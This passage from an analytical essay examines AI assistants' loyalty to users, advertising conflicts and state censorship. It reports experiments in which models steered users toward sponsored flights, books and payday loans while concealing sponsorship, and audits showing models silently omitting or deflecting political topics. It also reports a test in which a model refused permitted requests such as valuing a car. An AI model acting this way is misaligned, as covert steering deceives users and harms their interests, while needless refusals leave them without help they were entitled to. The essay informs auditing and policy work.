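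Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough. A user who never learns that an agent steered them can't sue, and the loss from one overpriced hotel room rarely justifies the legal costs. They also recommend privacy legislation, a way to verify which company controls an agent, and mandatory reports to the FTC when agents cause harm. One Senate proposal, the AI AGENT Act, would prohibit some self-serving behavior by agents, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

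### Putting loyalty in the contract

A provider could also accept duties of loyalty voluntarily. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Daniel Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 19, 2026, and found that none accepted such duties, even on paid plans.

None of the four expressly denied being a fiduciary either. They shift the risk to the user with warnings and limits on liability. Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude's output without independently confirming that it is accurate. OpenAI's users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as "a sole source of truth". Google caps its liability at $200 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater.

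These terms are ordinary for a chatbot but suit an intermediary badly, because people use it to avoid reading the originals. Under full filtering, the assistant would by definition be their only source. Balkin's premise about invited trust is also harder to apply, because the advertising encourages people to rely on the product while the contract tells them not to. The survey predates Dots and Muse, whose terms could differ.

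Some software companies accept such duties. Those that serve law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because a client could lose the right to keep secrets out of court if the firm shared them with an ordinary outsider. Greenwood traces this to a 1961 case about an accountant helping a lawyer. In a 2026 case, by contrast, a federal court refused to protect material that a defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative. The law firms' agreements show that such contracts are workable, but not that the market will offer them to everyone, since most consumers lack the money and the legal need that let law firms demand better terms.

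Greenwood proposes "Observable Contractual Loyalty", in which a provider promises specific behavior that outsiders can test. For example, a provider would promise that no seller's payment will influence a recommendation without disclosure, rather than simply promising to be loyal.

Greenwood tested the idea by giving an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, a list of fiduciary duties and a file describing what its user had authorized. In one example, it could spend up to $200 per purchase at approved sellers. He gave it 47 scenarios, and another model, GPT-4o, compared its answers with the behavior he expected. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

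All seven failures were refusals. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions. It also declined to recommend a restaurant. The authorization file limited what the model could buy, but the model also applied that limit to what it could discuss. Its refusal to produce a credit report on a man named John Doe for the user to give to a bank was easier to defend, since many people would want an assistant to ask some questions first.

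### What 47 scenarios can show

The test shows that even a fairly weak model can follow many loyalty rules when its instructions state them clearly, and that too much emphasis on limits can make the model unhelpful. An intermediary with the same fault might withhold useful news because nobody had explicitly authorized sharing it.

The test provides much less evidence about loyalty itself. Only two of the consumer scenarios and one of the business scenarios presented a conflict of interest that the software could score. The model passed all three, but an agent that let commissions sway it three times in ten would pass three independent tests about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The perfect business score is also weak evidence, because an agent with a true pass rate of 65 percent would pass seven such cases in a row about one time in 20.

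Some passes were nearly automatic. The model scored 40 out of 40 in the consumer set for giving users a chance to confirm or correct a transaction, but some of the requests, such as the restaurant recommendation, involved no transaction. In another scenario, Greenwood expected the model to disclose a commission, but the request didn't mention one, so the scoring software correctly marked the conflict-of-interest check as not applicable.

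The scenarios were also handpicked, so the scores don't predict how often an agent would fail in daily use. Greenwood acknowledges this and presents the results as a baseline for testing real products.

A larger set of similar scenarios still wouldn't test the situation that worries Khan and Pozen. Greenwood's model had instructions to be loyal, but a disloyal provider would instruct or train its model differently and wouldn't publish those instructions. The scoring also covers only the agent's visible answers, so it would miss a disloyal omission.

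### A recall, a summary and bad news

In shopping, a user's interests are often fairly clear. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who wants the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent compares price, efficiency and reliability, while a disloyal one favors the manufacturer that pays the highest commission. Bob can later check the price elsewhere and find out whether the machine works.

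Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must advance its user's interests or only avoid doing harm. The difference matters more when an agent filters information than when it makes purchases, because the user has no price to compare and may never find out what they missed.

Suppose a user's mailbox contains the receipt for a space heater. The maker, which pays the assistant's provider for referrals, recalls the heater because it can catch fire, but the recall never appears in the user's brief. The user can't tell why from the brief alone. If the provider told the assistant to protect its partner, the omission is a plain breach of loyalty. If the assistant mistook the notice for a promotion, it is a failure of care. Or the user may have asked the assistant to hide all mail from manufacturers, in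 which case it followed an instruction that the user surely didn't mean to cover fire hazards.

Disclosure wouldn't help much here, because knowing that the maker pays the provider doesn't tell the user that the heater is dangerous. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) suggests a better approach, in which the law could presume certain conduct to be disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. If an assistant left out a safety notice about a paying partner, the provider would have to use its records to explain why. An auditor could also send recall notices to test accounts. If the assistant dropped, hypothetically, 12 percent of partners' notices and 3 percent of everyone else's, honest mistakes would be a poor explanation for the difference.

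Most users' heaters won't catch fire, so few could prove a loss. But Genasci Smith and colleagues note that under agency law, a lawyer who trades stocks using a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not the client suffers harm. The same rule could apply to a provider that hid the recall.

An honest but misleading summary is harder to deal with. The earlier summary of the hospital's night closure reported the two extra doctors but not the 25-minute drive. If the assistant's provider has no connection to the hospital, nobody profits from the omission, so loyalty is not at issue. The assistant may still not have been careful enough, but there is no standard yet for judging that. Courts can ask what a competent doctor would have done, but even experienced editors disagree about what makes a news selection good.

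If the assistant knows from the family calendar that the user's father has heart disease, leaving out the drive would be careless by almost any standard. For a user with no such need, the omission mainly affects their opinion of the closure, and nobody can say which opinion is in their best interest. An assistant would be less loyal if it chose facts based on what it decided its user ought to think.

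The law could more safely regulate how a provider makes its summaries than whether they are fair. It could, for instance, ban hidden payments and require links to the originals. A regulator who ruled on the fairness of a news summary would come close to editing a newspaper. Balkin's free-speech argument probably doesn't cover such rulings, since it concerns companies that misuse what they know about their users. Khan and Pozen doubt that it would protect even ordinary privacy rules in court.

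Users can also want something that may hurt them. Suppose someone asks their assistant to leave out bad news for a month. They lose little if it drops stories about a distant war. But then a clinic writes that the user's test result was abnormal and that they should call by Friday. Richards and Hartzog ask whether loyalty means obedience or acting in people's best interests, and here the two conflict. An assistant modeled on an obedient lawyer might withhold the message, while one modeled on a trustee might show it.

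Neither seems right as a fixed rule. A user who asks for a month without bad news probably hasn't thought about test results, so the assistant should ask in advance whether to make exceptions for health, money and deadlines. If it never asked, it could tell the user to call the clinic by Friday without giving the result. Many people would guess that something was wrong, but they could still act in time. The assistant has more reason to obey a user who had thought about it and wanted no exceptions, at least where only that user is at risk.

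The request also has to come from the user. An assistant that drops war stories because the user skipped a few isn't following an instruction. A provider that earns more when users feel good and come back has a reason to treat those skips as a request for happier news.

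## When the assistant serves its provider or advertisers

An assistant has a conflict of interest when its provider, or a business that pays the provider, could gain from an answer that is worse for the user. The conflict exists even if every answer is honest, just as a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict before hearing its case. The assistant steers users when this conflict changes what it shows them. A company's business model is enough to show a conflict, but showing that the assistant steers users requires evidence of what it does.

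Five conflicts could affect a morning brief. The examples are invented:

| Conflict | Example | Likely way in | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | A hotel that pays for bookings comes first | Ranking, hidden instructions | A label, or a lower price elsewhere |
| The provider's own products | Every suggested video is on the provider's own site | Retrieval, ranking | The same company's name recurring |
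| Longer use | The brief ends with a teaser that invites another chat | Training | More time spent than planned |
| The provider's reputation | The brief omits a lawsuit against the provider | Hidden instructions, training | Nothing, unless the story turns up elsewhere |
| The owner's politics | The brief describes a tax in the owner's preferred terms | Training, hidden instructions, retrieval | A slant, mainly by comparison with another assistant |

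### How a conflict reaches the answer

Suppose a user's car insurance is due for renewal, and one insurer pays the assistant's provider for each new customer. The provider could train the model on records of which answers led to sales, so that it learned to favor the insurer without being told to. It could add "prefer our partners" to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which users normally don't see. It could limit the search tool to partners, so that even an impartial model would omit cheaper offers from other insurers. Or it could let the model find every offer and then move the partner's to the top.

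A leaked system prompt would reveal an instruction to favor the provider or advertisers, but training the same bias into the model leaves no written instruction to find. Even the provider might not know about the bias if it had only rewarded answers after which people bought something or kept chatting. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises this worry and questions how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue to put accuracy ahead of profit.

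An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers. If a partner's laptops are expensive but have long battery life, an assistant that asks about travel and never about budget will recommend them. The user will think the recommendation followed from their own answers, and in a sense it did.

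Paying for a subscription removes the advertisers, but a subscriber's brief could still leave out the lawsuit or adopt the owner's politics. A second assistant from a rival company is a fairly good check on both of these problems, because the rival has no reason to protect the first company or its owner. It is a weaker check on paid placement, since the same insurer can pay both companies.

### Advertising in AI products in 2026

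OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. The ads appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, while Plus and Pro have none. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features.

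OpenAI's rule is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to the company's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. OpenAI doesn't accept political ads for now, and it keeps other ads away from conversations about health or politics. Chief executive Sam Altman made a broader promise in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, saying that the company would not accept money to influence ChatGPT's answers. Neither statement covers OpenAI's interest in its own products. OpenAI also says it doesn't "optimize for time spent", though longer conversations create more places for ads.

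The separation runs in only one direction, because the ad system reads the conversation and, with personalization on, can also draw on past chats and memory. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said in February that the most relevant ad would be shown first, but the company's help page now lists advertisers' bids alongside relevance. In September, OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. None of this breaks the rule, but it brings advertising closer to the conversation.

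Google has shown ads above, below and within its AI Overviews since October 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported a rollout to everyone in the US using Google's mobile app. It has taken a different position on the Gemini app, which includes Daily Brief. AdWeek reported that Google had told clients to expect ads in Gemini in 2026, but Dan Taylor, Google's vice president for ads, denied this in December 2025. 9to5Google's *Google says there are ‘no plans’ to put ads in the Gemini* (2025) quotes Taylor as writing that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that", though PPC Land reported that marketers noticed the word "current".

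Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems protects users' privacy, but it doesn't rule out letting businesses pay to influence what Muse recommends.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations. The company acknowledges that advertising helps people discover products and pays for free services such as email, but it considers ads incompatible with an assistant for work and deep thinking. The pledge removes only one of the five conflicts, because Anthropic still has its own products and reputation to protect.

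### What models do when told to favor a sponsor

ChatGPT's ads sit outside the answer. Experiments have tested what would happen if a provider put the sponsor's interest inside it.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favor airlines that paid the company a commission. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

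Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They measured the user's loss as the extra cost divided by wealth, so paying $800 more is a loss of 40 percent for someone with $2,000 and 0.4 percent for someone with $200,000. Most models took this loss into account, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. They seem to have followed a suggestion from the company while giving some weight to the user's interests, rather than maximizing the company's income.

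In another test, the user asked to book a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a fact-checker would have passed most of these answers. But on average, when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time and hid the price 21 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship in nearly every case.

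Telling models to serve the user didn't reliably help. When Wu and colleagues told them to consider only the customer's interests, many became more loyal to the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that such an instruction will override others in the system prompt.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. Sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the others cost $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. GPT-4o did so in 45 percent, while Wu's results implied roughly 71 percent. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, so rates like these can go out of date quickly.

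The worst results came when a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models promoted these loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than two percentage points.

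Maier and colleagues also found a simple defense. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the open models and from 53 percent to zero in the OpenAI models. This worked because the model had information on both flights and the user knew there was a choice to make. Someone reading a morning brief doesn't know which items to ask for a comparison of. A table also can't include an offer that the search tool never retrieved.

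The team caught an error in its own work that others who audit assistants can learn from. At first, its software reported that models concealed sponsorship only 3 percent of the time, because the model acting as judge had access to the other models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. When the team gave the judge only what the user would see, the open models' concealment rate was 72 percent.

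### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

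Afterward, participants reported whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
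| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any steering. Since 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book, at least 38.9 percent chose one without noticing any steering, although some would have picked it anyway. The warning and labels made no statistically clear difference to people's choices.

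The chatbot's treatment of the other books helps explain why. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it often gave the unsponsored books caveats or flat descriptions. These two habits predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. Salvi and colleagues didn't control which habits the chatbot used, so this doesn't prove cause, but it suggests much of the persuasion came from what they call "selective neglect". A label on the sponsored book doesn't show users that the chatbot gave a rival book a dull description.

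The harm to these readers was probably small. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, about a third of participants kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were as good as the rest, and participants didn't pay for them. The sponsored books' authors gained at other authors' expense. In the flight tests the user would have paid twice as much, but no real person bought a ticket. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* points out that a model's choice of product doesn't measure how well off a person ends up.

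After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, but barely changed among those who had used the search page.

People also can't rely on lower quality in the rest of an answer as a sign that it contains an ad. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that having a model work ads into its responses lowered its scores by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks.

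### Amazon, Google and the limits of the evidence

These experiments show that models will steer people if a company asks them to, but not that any company has asked. The evidence about real shopping agents is mostly about incentives. In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app. In May 2026, it merged the agent into Alexa for Shopping, which makes recommendations based on a person's whole shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that Amazon has reason to keep people in its app, collect data on purchases from its competitors, and favor its advertising partners. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against others. However, Genasci Smith and colleagues write only that the agent could "potentially" steer people, and they report no case in which it did.

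There is somewhat more evidence about Google, because the search comparison described earlier found a pattern in real output, not just an incentive. Google's AI systems gave extra visibility to its own properties. They may have done so because the properties belong to Google or because they were useful. Google owns YouTube, for example, and a video may be the best answer to a question about fixing a tap. A researcher would need to compare Google's pages with equally useful ones from other companies to separate the two explanations.

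Kapoor and colleagues expect such conflicts to matter more as people delegate more. Today a shopper can leave a platform and do their own research, though it is inconvenient. Someone who relies on an agent for everyday purchases has fewer occasions to do that, so they have fewer chances to discover that the agent has been favoring its provider.

### The case for advertising, and what a label can't cover

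The best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI credits ads with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week, most of whom couldn't afford a loyal agent at $1,000 a month. An assistant with labeled ads may well serve a poor user better than no assistant.

Separating ads from answers also seems to work, at least in part. When Salvi's chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, people chose the sponsored ones only slightly more often than chance. The large effects came when the sponsor's interest shaped the text. This supports OpenAI's current rule and is a reason to watch how closely the company keeps to it as formats change. Sponsored Agents are a harder case because people who click an ad know they are talking to a business, but that knowledge may not protect them. More than half of the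 readers in Salvi's experiment chose a sponsored book even with a warning and labels.

Defenders can add that competition and reputation keep providers honest. Users who dislike ads can pay for a plan without them or switch to Claude, and a company caught selling its answers would lose trust that took years to build. The drop after Salvi's participants learned the truth suggests that this risk is real. But both pressures depend on somebody noticing the steering. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, which is consistent with harmless ads but also with steering that users hadn't noticed.

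Omissions are the hardest test for all these defenses. Suppose a rival insurer emails the user a renewal offer $300 cheaper than the partner's. The assistant files the email among the morning's 120 discarded items and shows the partner's offer, correctly labeled "Sponsored." The label doesn't reveal the cheaper offer, and to disclose the omission, the assistant would have to mention the offer it left out. The user won't switch assistants over an email they never saw, and the provider's reputation won't suffer either. A legal duty of loyalty would forbid this omission, but someone would still have to detect it.

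OpenAI's rule forbids dropping the email because of a payment, and outsiders could partly test whether the company follows it. They could give ad-supported and ad-free accounts the same questions and mail, then compare how often advertisers and their rivals appeared in the answers. The accounts would need to use the same model, since a free plan may run a weaker one that makes more mistakes. The comparison would still miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into that model.

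## State-mandated assistants as points of censorship and surveillance

Unlike advertisers, who can pay an assistant's provider, a government can give it orders. An assistant that handles most of what people read would be useful to a censor as a chokepoint, a place that much of the information has to pass through and one party can control. A state that controls a chokepoint doesn't have to find every writer or watch every reader.

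Suppose residents plan a demonstration against the overnight closure of their hospital's emergency department, and the government wants few people to come. If it blocks the website with the details, visitors get an error message, know something is missing and can look elsewhere. An assistant can leave the demonstration out of a user's morning brief, or say instead that residents "may submit comments", and the brief will still look complete.

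The assistant also sees what people ask. A network operator can usually tell which site someone visited, but a question can reveal a plan the person may not have told anyone about, as when someone asks whether the police may photograph demonstrators. An assistant can also give different people different answers. It could hide news of a demonstration only from people who live nearby, so a journalist checking from the capital would get an ordinary answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. If the assistant leaves information out of an answer without refusing, even the user doesn't see that it is missing.

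If the organizers also put up posters all over town, though, the omission achieves little.

### Four levers

A government can gain power over assistants in four ways, and it can use any of them without the others.

| Lever | What the state does | Nearest example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Makes companies install, or people use, a particular assistant | Russia's list of preinstalled software for 2027 |
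| Licensing | Decides which assistants companies may offer | China's registration of public AI services |
| Rules on answers | Prescribes what assistants may write | China's ban on content that threatens state power |
| Access to records | Obtains users' questions and the replies | China's duty to report illegal use |

A government with access to an assistant's records can monitor its users even if the assistant answers honestly, and democracies have this power too. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

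As of early December 2026, no state is known to require its citizens to use a particular AI assistant. Russia has come closest, with a rule that companies must preinstall one, though nobody has to open it. Since 2021 Russia has required companies to preinstall Russian software on the devices they sell there. Jin (2026) reported in *Правительство России утвердило список приложений для предустановки в 2027 году* that the list for devices sold from January 1, 2027 contains 40 programs, and that the only new one is Alisa AI, an assistant from the search company Yandex.

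A separate draft decree could go further, but accounts of it differ. In August, *Минцифры предложило новый порядок выбора ИИ-помощников на устройствах* (2026), in the government newspaper Российская газета, described a screen on which owners of new devices would choose a Russian assistant, a foreign one or none. In September, Открытые системы's *Предустановку «Алисы AI» сделают обязательной* (2026) reported that the draft would make the preinstalled assistant impossible to delete and let it update itself, run in the background and respond to voice commands. But Yandex says the text doesn't prohibit deletion and that owners could turn the assistant off or choose a foreign one, according to androidinsider.ru's *Алису AI сделают неудаляемой на смартфонах* (2026). The digital ministry says use would be voluntary, and it was still revising the draft at the end of September.

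The rule on which assistants qualify may matter more than whether people can delete them. According to Открытые системы, the draft covers programs whose model has "national" or "sovereign" status, two categories in Russia's new AI law. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, explain that both categories require a Russian developer, answers generated and stored in Russian-owned data centers in Russia, and an assessment against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under the proposal, laboratories would question each model and try to get around its safeguards, and the digital ministry would make the final decision. The ministry is drafting the rules with the FSB, the security service.

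The requirements for the two categories take effect on March 1, 2027, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). If Russia adopts both the decree and the values test, an assistant would have to pass the test to gain the status it needs for a place on phones. Its answers would also be stored in Russia, where the authorities can demand them.

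### Green Dam and Max

In May 2009, China ordered computer makers to supply a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort with every PC sold from July 1. The government said it would protect children from pornography. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that its word lists also covered politics and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and that any website could exploit flaws in the program to take over the computer. Chinese users, computer makers and foreign governments objected. The government postponed the requirement the day before it was due to start, and in August it made the filter optional for private buyers but kept it mandatory for schools and internet cafés.

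In late 2025, India ordered phone makers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraud and stolen phones, but withdrew the order within a week.

Green Dam was easy to oppose because few people would have missed it. Max, a Russian messaging app from the social media company VK, is harder to do without. *The Max Messenger* (2026), a technical analysis by the digital security lab InterSecLab, traces how it spread. Russia blocked the messaging app Signal in August 2024, made Max compulsory on new phones and tablets in September 2025, blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and began blocking Telegram on a large scale in March. People also increasingly need Max for government services, including enrolling a child in school.

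By September 2026, 89 million Russians had registered on the messenger Max. A regional official quoted in Вечерняя Казань's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров* (2026) acknowledged that this was a result of the restrictions on other messengers, but argued that so many people wouldn't use a service that was really inconvenient. The restrictions and the app's convenience may both have contributed. A state-mandated AI assistant could spread in the same way, since many people already want an assistant.

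VK can read every message on Max. It can also remotely change how the app behaves for a single account, without an update or any visible sign, including whether the app detects VPNs (tools that get around blocking) or transcribes voice messages. InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the Russian state had used any of this against a particular person.

Such settings make audits much weaker. If an assistant treated one account in a thousand differently, an auditor with 50 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of those accounts (1 − 0.999^50 = 0.049). If the provider chose its targets based on what users had asked, it might never select a test account.

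Max, Russia's state-backed messaging app, already influences what people read and records some of it. Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026) reports that new accounts receive a list of 25 recommended channels that includes state media and officials. The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026) reports that VK added users' interactions with channels and content to the data covered by Max's privacy policy.

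The restrictions haven't fully worked. In October, WhatsApp's audience on Android phones in Russia grew for the first time since the blocking began, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). But Max, the app that the state requires, doesn't send messages while it detects a VPN on the phone. Users who don't know a way around this have to turn off the VPN that lets them read independent news before they can send a message.

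### How China regulates answers

China controls which AI assistants companies may offer and what those assistants may write, though it doesn't require a particular one. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. All providers must keep out content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. If they find someone using the service illegally, they must limit or suspend the account, keep the records and report the matter.

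Officials can't check every answer, so companies do most of the checking. A technical document from 2024, since turned into a national standard, sets out how they should test a model. They compile at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A company therefore can't pass by having its model refuse everything about politics, which gives it a reason to train the model to reply blandly instead.

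Companies can enforce censorship rules with a separate filter that blocks requests, or by training the model itself to avoid a subject. Trained avoidance doesn't produce the error message that a filter often does, and it remains when somebody else downloads the model.

Companies also have reason to restrict more than the state wants. Liu and colleagues note that rulers tolerate some criticism because it reveals corruption and failed policies. A company gets none of those benefits and risks punishment if it allows an answer the state objects to.

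### Audits of refusals and omissions

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined how often the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoided a subject without refusing to answer. In February and March 2025 they asked it, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics about which the Chinese authorities had censored articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the reasoning with the answer.

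The model gave an error or an empty reply on 12 topics (1.9 percent). On another 72 (11.1 percent), its reasoning addressed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires. An audit that counted only errors and empty replies would have found 12 of the 84 cases. Matching key words can wrongly flag an answer that discusses the topic in other terms, and it also missed answers that kept a key word but left out the awkward facts.

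Liu and colleagues tested newer models with requests that were identical except for the place names and the word for the government. All the requests concerned lawful, peaceful activity, such as organizing a petition. The results in English were as follows:

| Models | Refused when set in China | When set in a foreign democracy | When set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
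| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one study, Kimi explained how to organize a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The American models were also more cautious about China. The study doesn't establish why, but the risk to the user is one possible reason.

The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests for help mobilizing people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the cause was pro-government, they refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilize. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors focused on posts that could bring people together. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Three of the four models classified 95 percent of such requests correctly when asked, so an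 inability to tell criticism from organizing doesn't explain the extra refusals.

In Chinese, the models often deflected instead, for instance by sending people to official channels or heavily qualifying their replies. Deflections made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. An auditor who tested only in English, or counted only refusals, would miss much of this.

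These results are strong evidence of how the models behave, but they don't prove that Chinese regulation caused the behavior, since the companies' training data and methods also differ. The requests also asked for help with political activity, and a model that won't help write a petition might still mention one in a morning brief.

Overall refusal rates are much less informative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of it, GPT-5 1.2 percent, and DeepSeek 2.5 percent in English. Although DeepSeek's rate was lower than GPT-4.1's, the topics it refused included freedom of speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals.

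A state can also influence models it doesn't regulate. Liu and colleagues cite research by Waight and others that found state-controlled media in the text used to train language models. Training on such text can lead a model to give more favorable descriptions of the leaders and institutions the text promotes. The state doesn't have to give any provider an order, and an audit of refusals wouldn't detect the influence, because the model still answers.

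### Pressure on models in democracies

Democratic governments have mostly used money and investigations to influence AI assistants. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. If the government ends a contract because a model doesn't meet these principles, it can charge the company for taking the model out of service.

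The order is much weaker than China's system because it covers only what the government buys, and companies can comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. Any buyer may reasonably ask for accurate software, but here the government decides what counts as neutral, and a company that trains one model for all its customers may adjust it for everyone to keep a large contract. The research on summaries suggests that calm wording can also shift opinion, so a model could satisfy the order and still favor a side.

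Officials can also pressure companies without buying anything from them. That same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The companies could go to court, which Chinese companies can't realistically do against their regulator. Some might still change the answer because that is cheaper than litigation, just as they might change it to please an owner with strong political views.

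### The case for a public assistant

A state-backed assistant could also help people. In July 2026, South Korea opened bidding for a free, optional chatbot and public-service agent for all its citizens (Stan 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The program runs through 2030 and requires 50 percent domestic models. People who can't afford a subscription would get an assistant without depending on advertisers.

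Independence is the other main reason. *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that nearly 23 million of South Korea's 51 million people used ChatGPT in February. A decision by one American company, or by the US government, could therefore affect close to half the country. Russia's digital ministry similarly argues that its rules would keep modern assistants available if foreign ones became restricted. This argument justifies building a domestic assistant but not blocking foreign ones, since people are more independent when they can use both.

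Protecting children is a good reason to offer parents a filter, but it justifies less than governments sometimes claim. Green Dam would have been installed even on computers in homes without children, and its word lists went well beyond pornography.

The most important safeguard is that people should be able to enroll a child in school or see a doctor without the assistant, since Max became hard to avoid partly because people needed it for such tasks. Russia's August draft included another good safeguard, a screen offering rival assistants and the option of none. Qiu and colleagues call for systematic audits of censorship in widely used models. Liu's results suggest that auditors should test in the local language, swap place names and count deflections. Because settings can differ between accounts, a provider could show users every setting that applies to them, though outsiders would need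 access to the provider's servers to confirm that the list was complete. Keeping conversations on the user's device, or requiring a court order to read them, would limit surveillance.

### Can a model at home get around the chokepoint?

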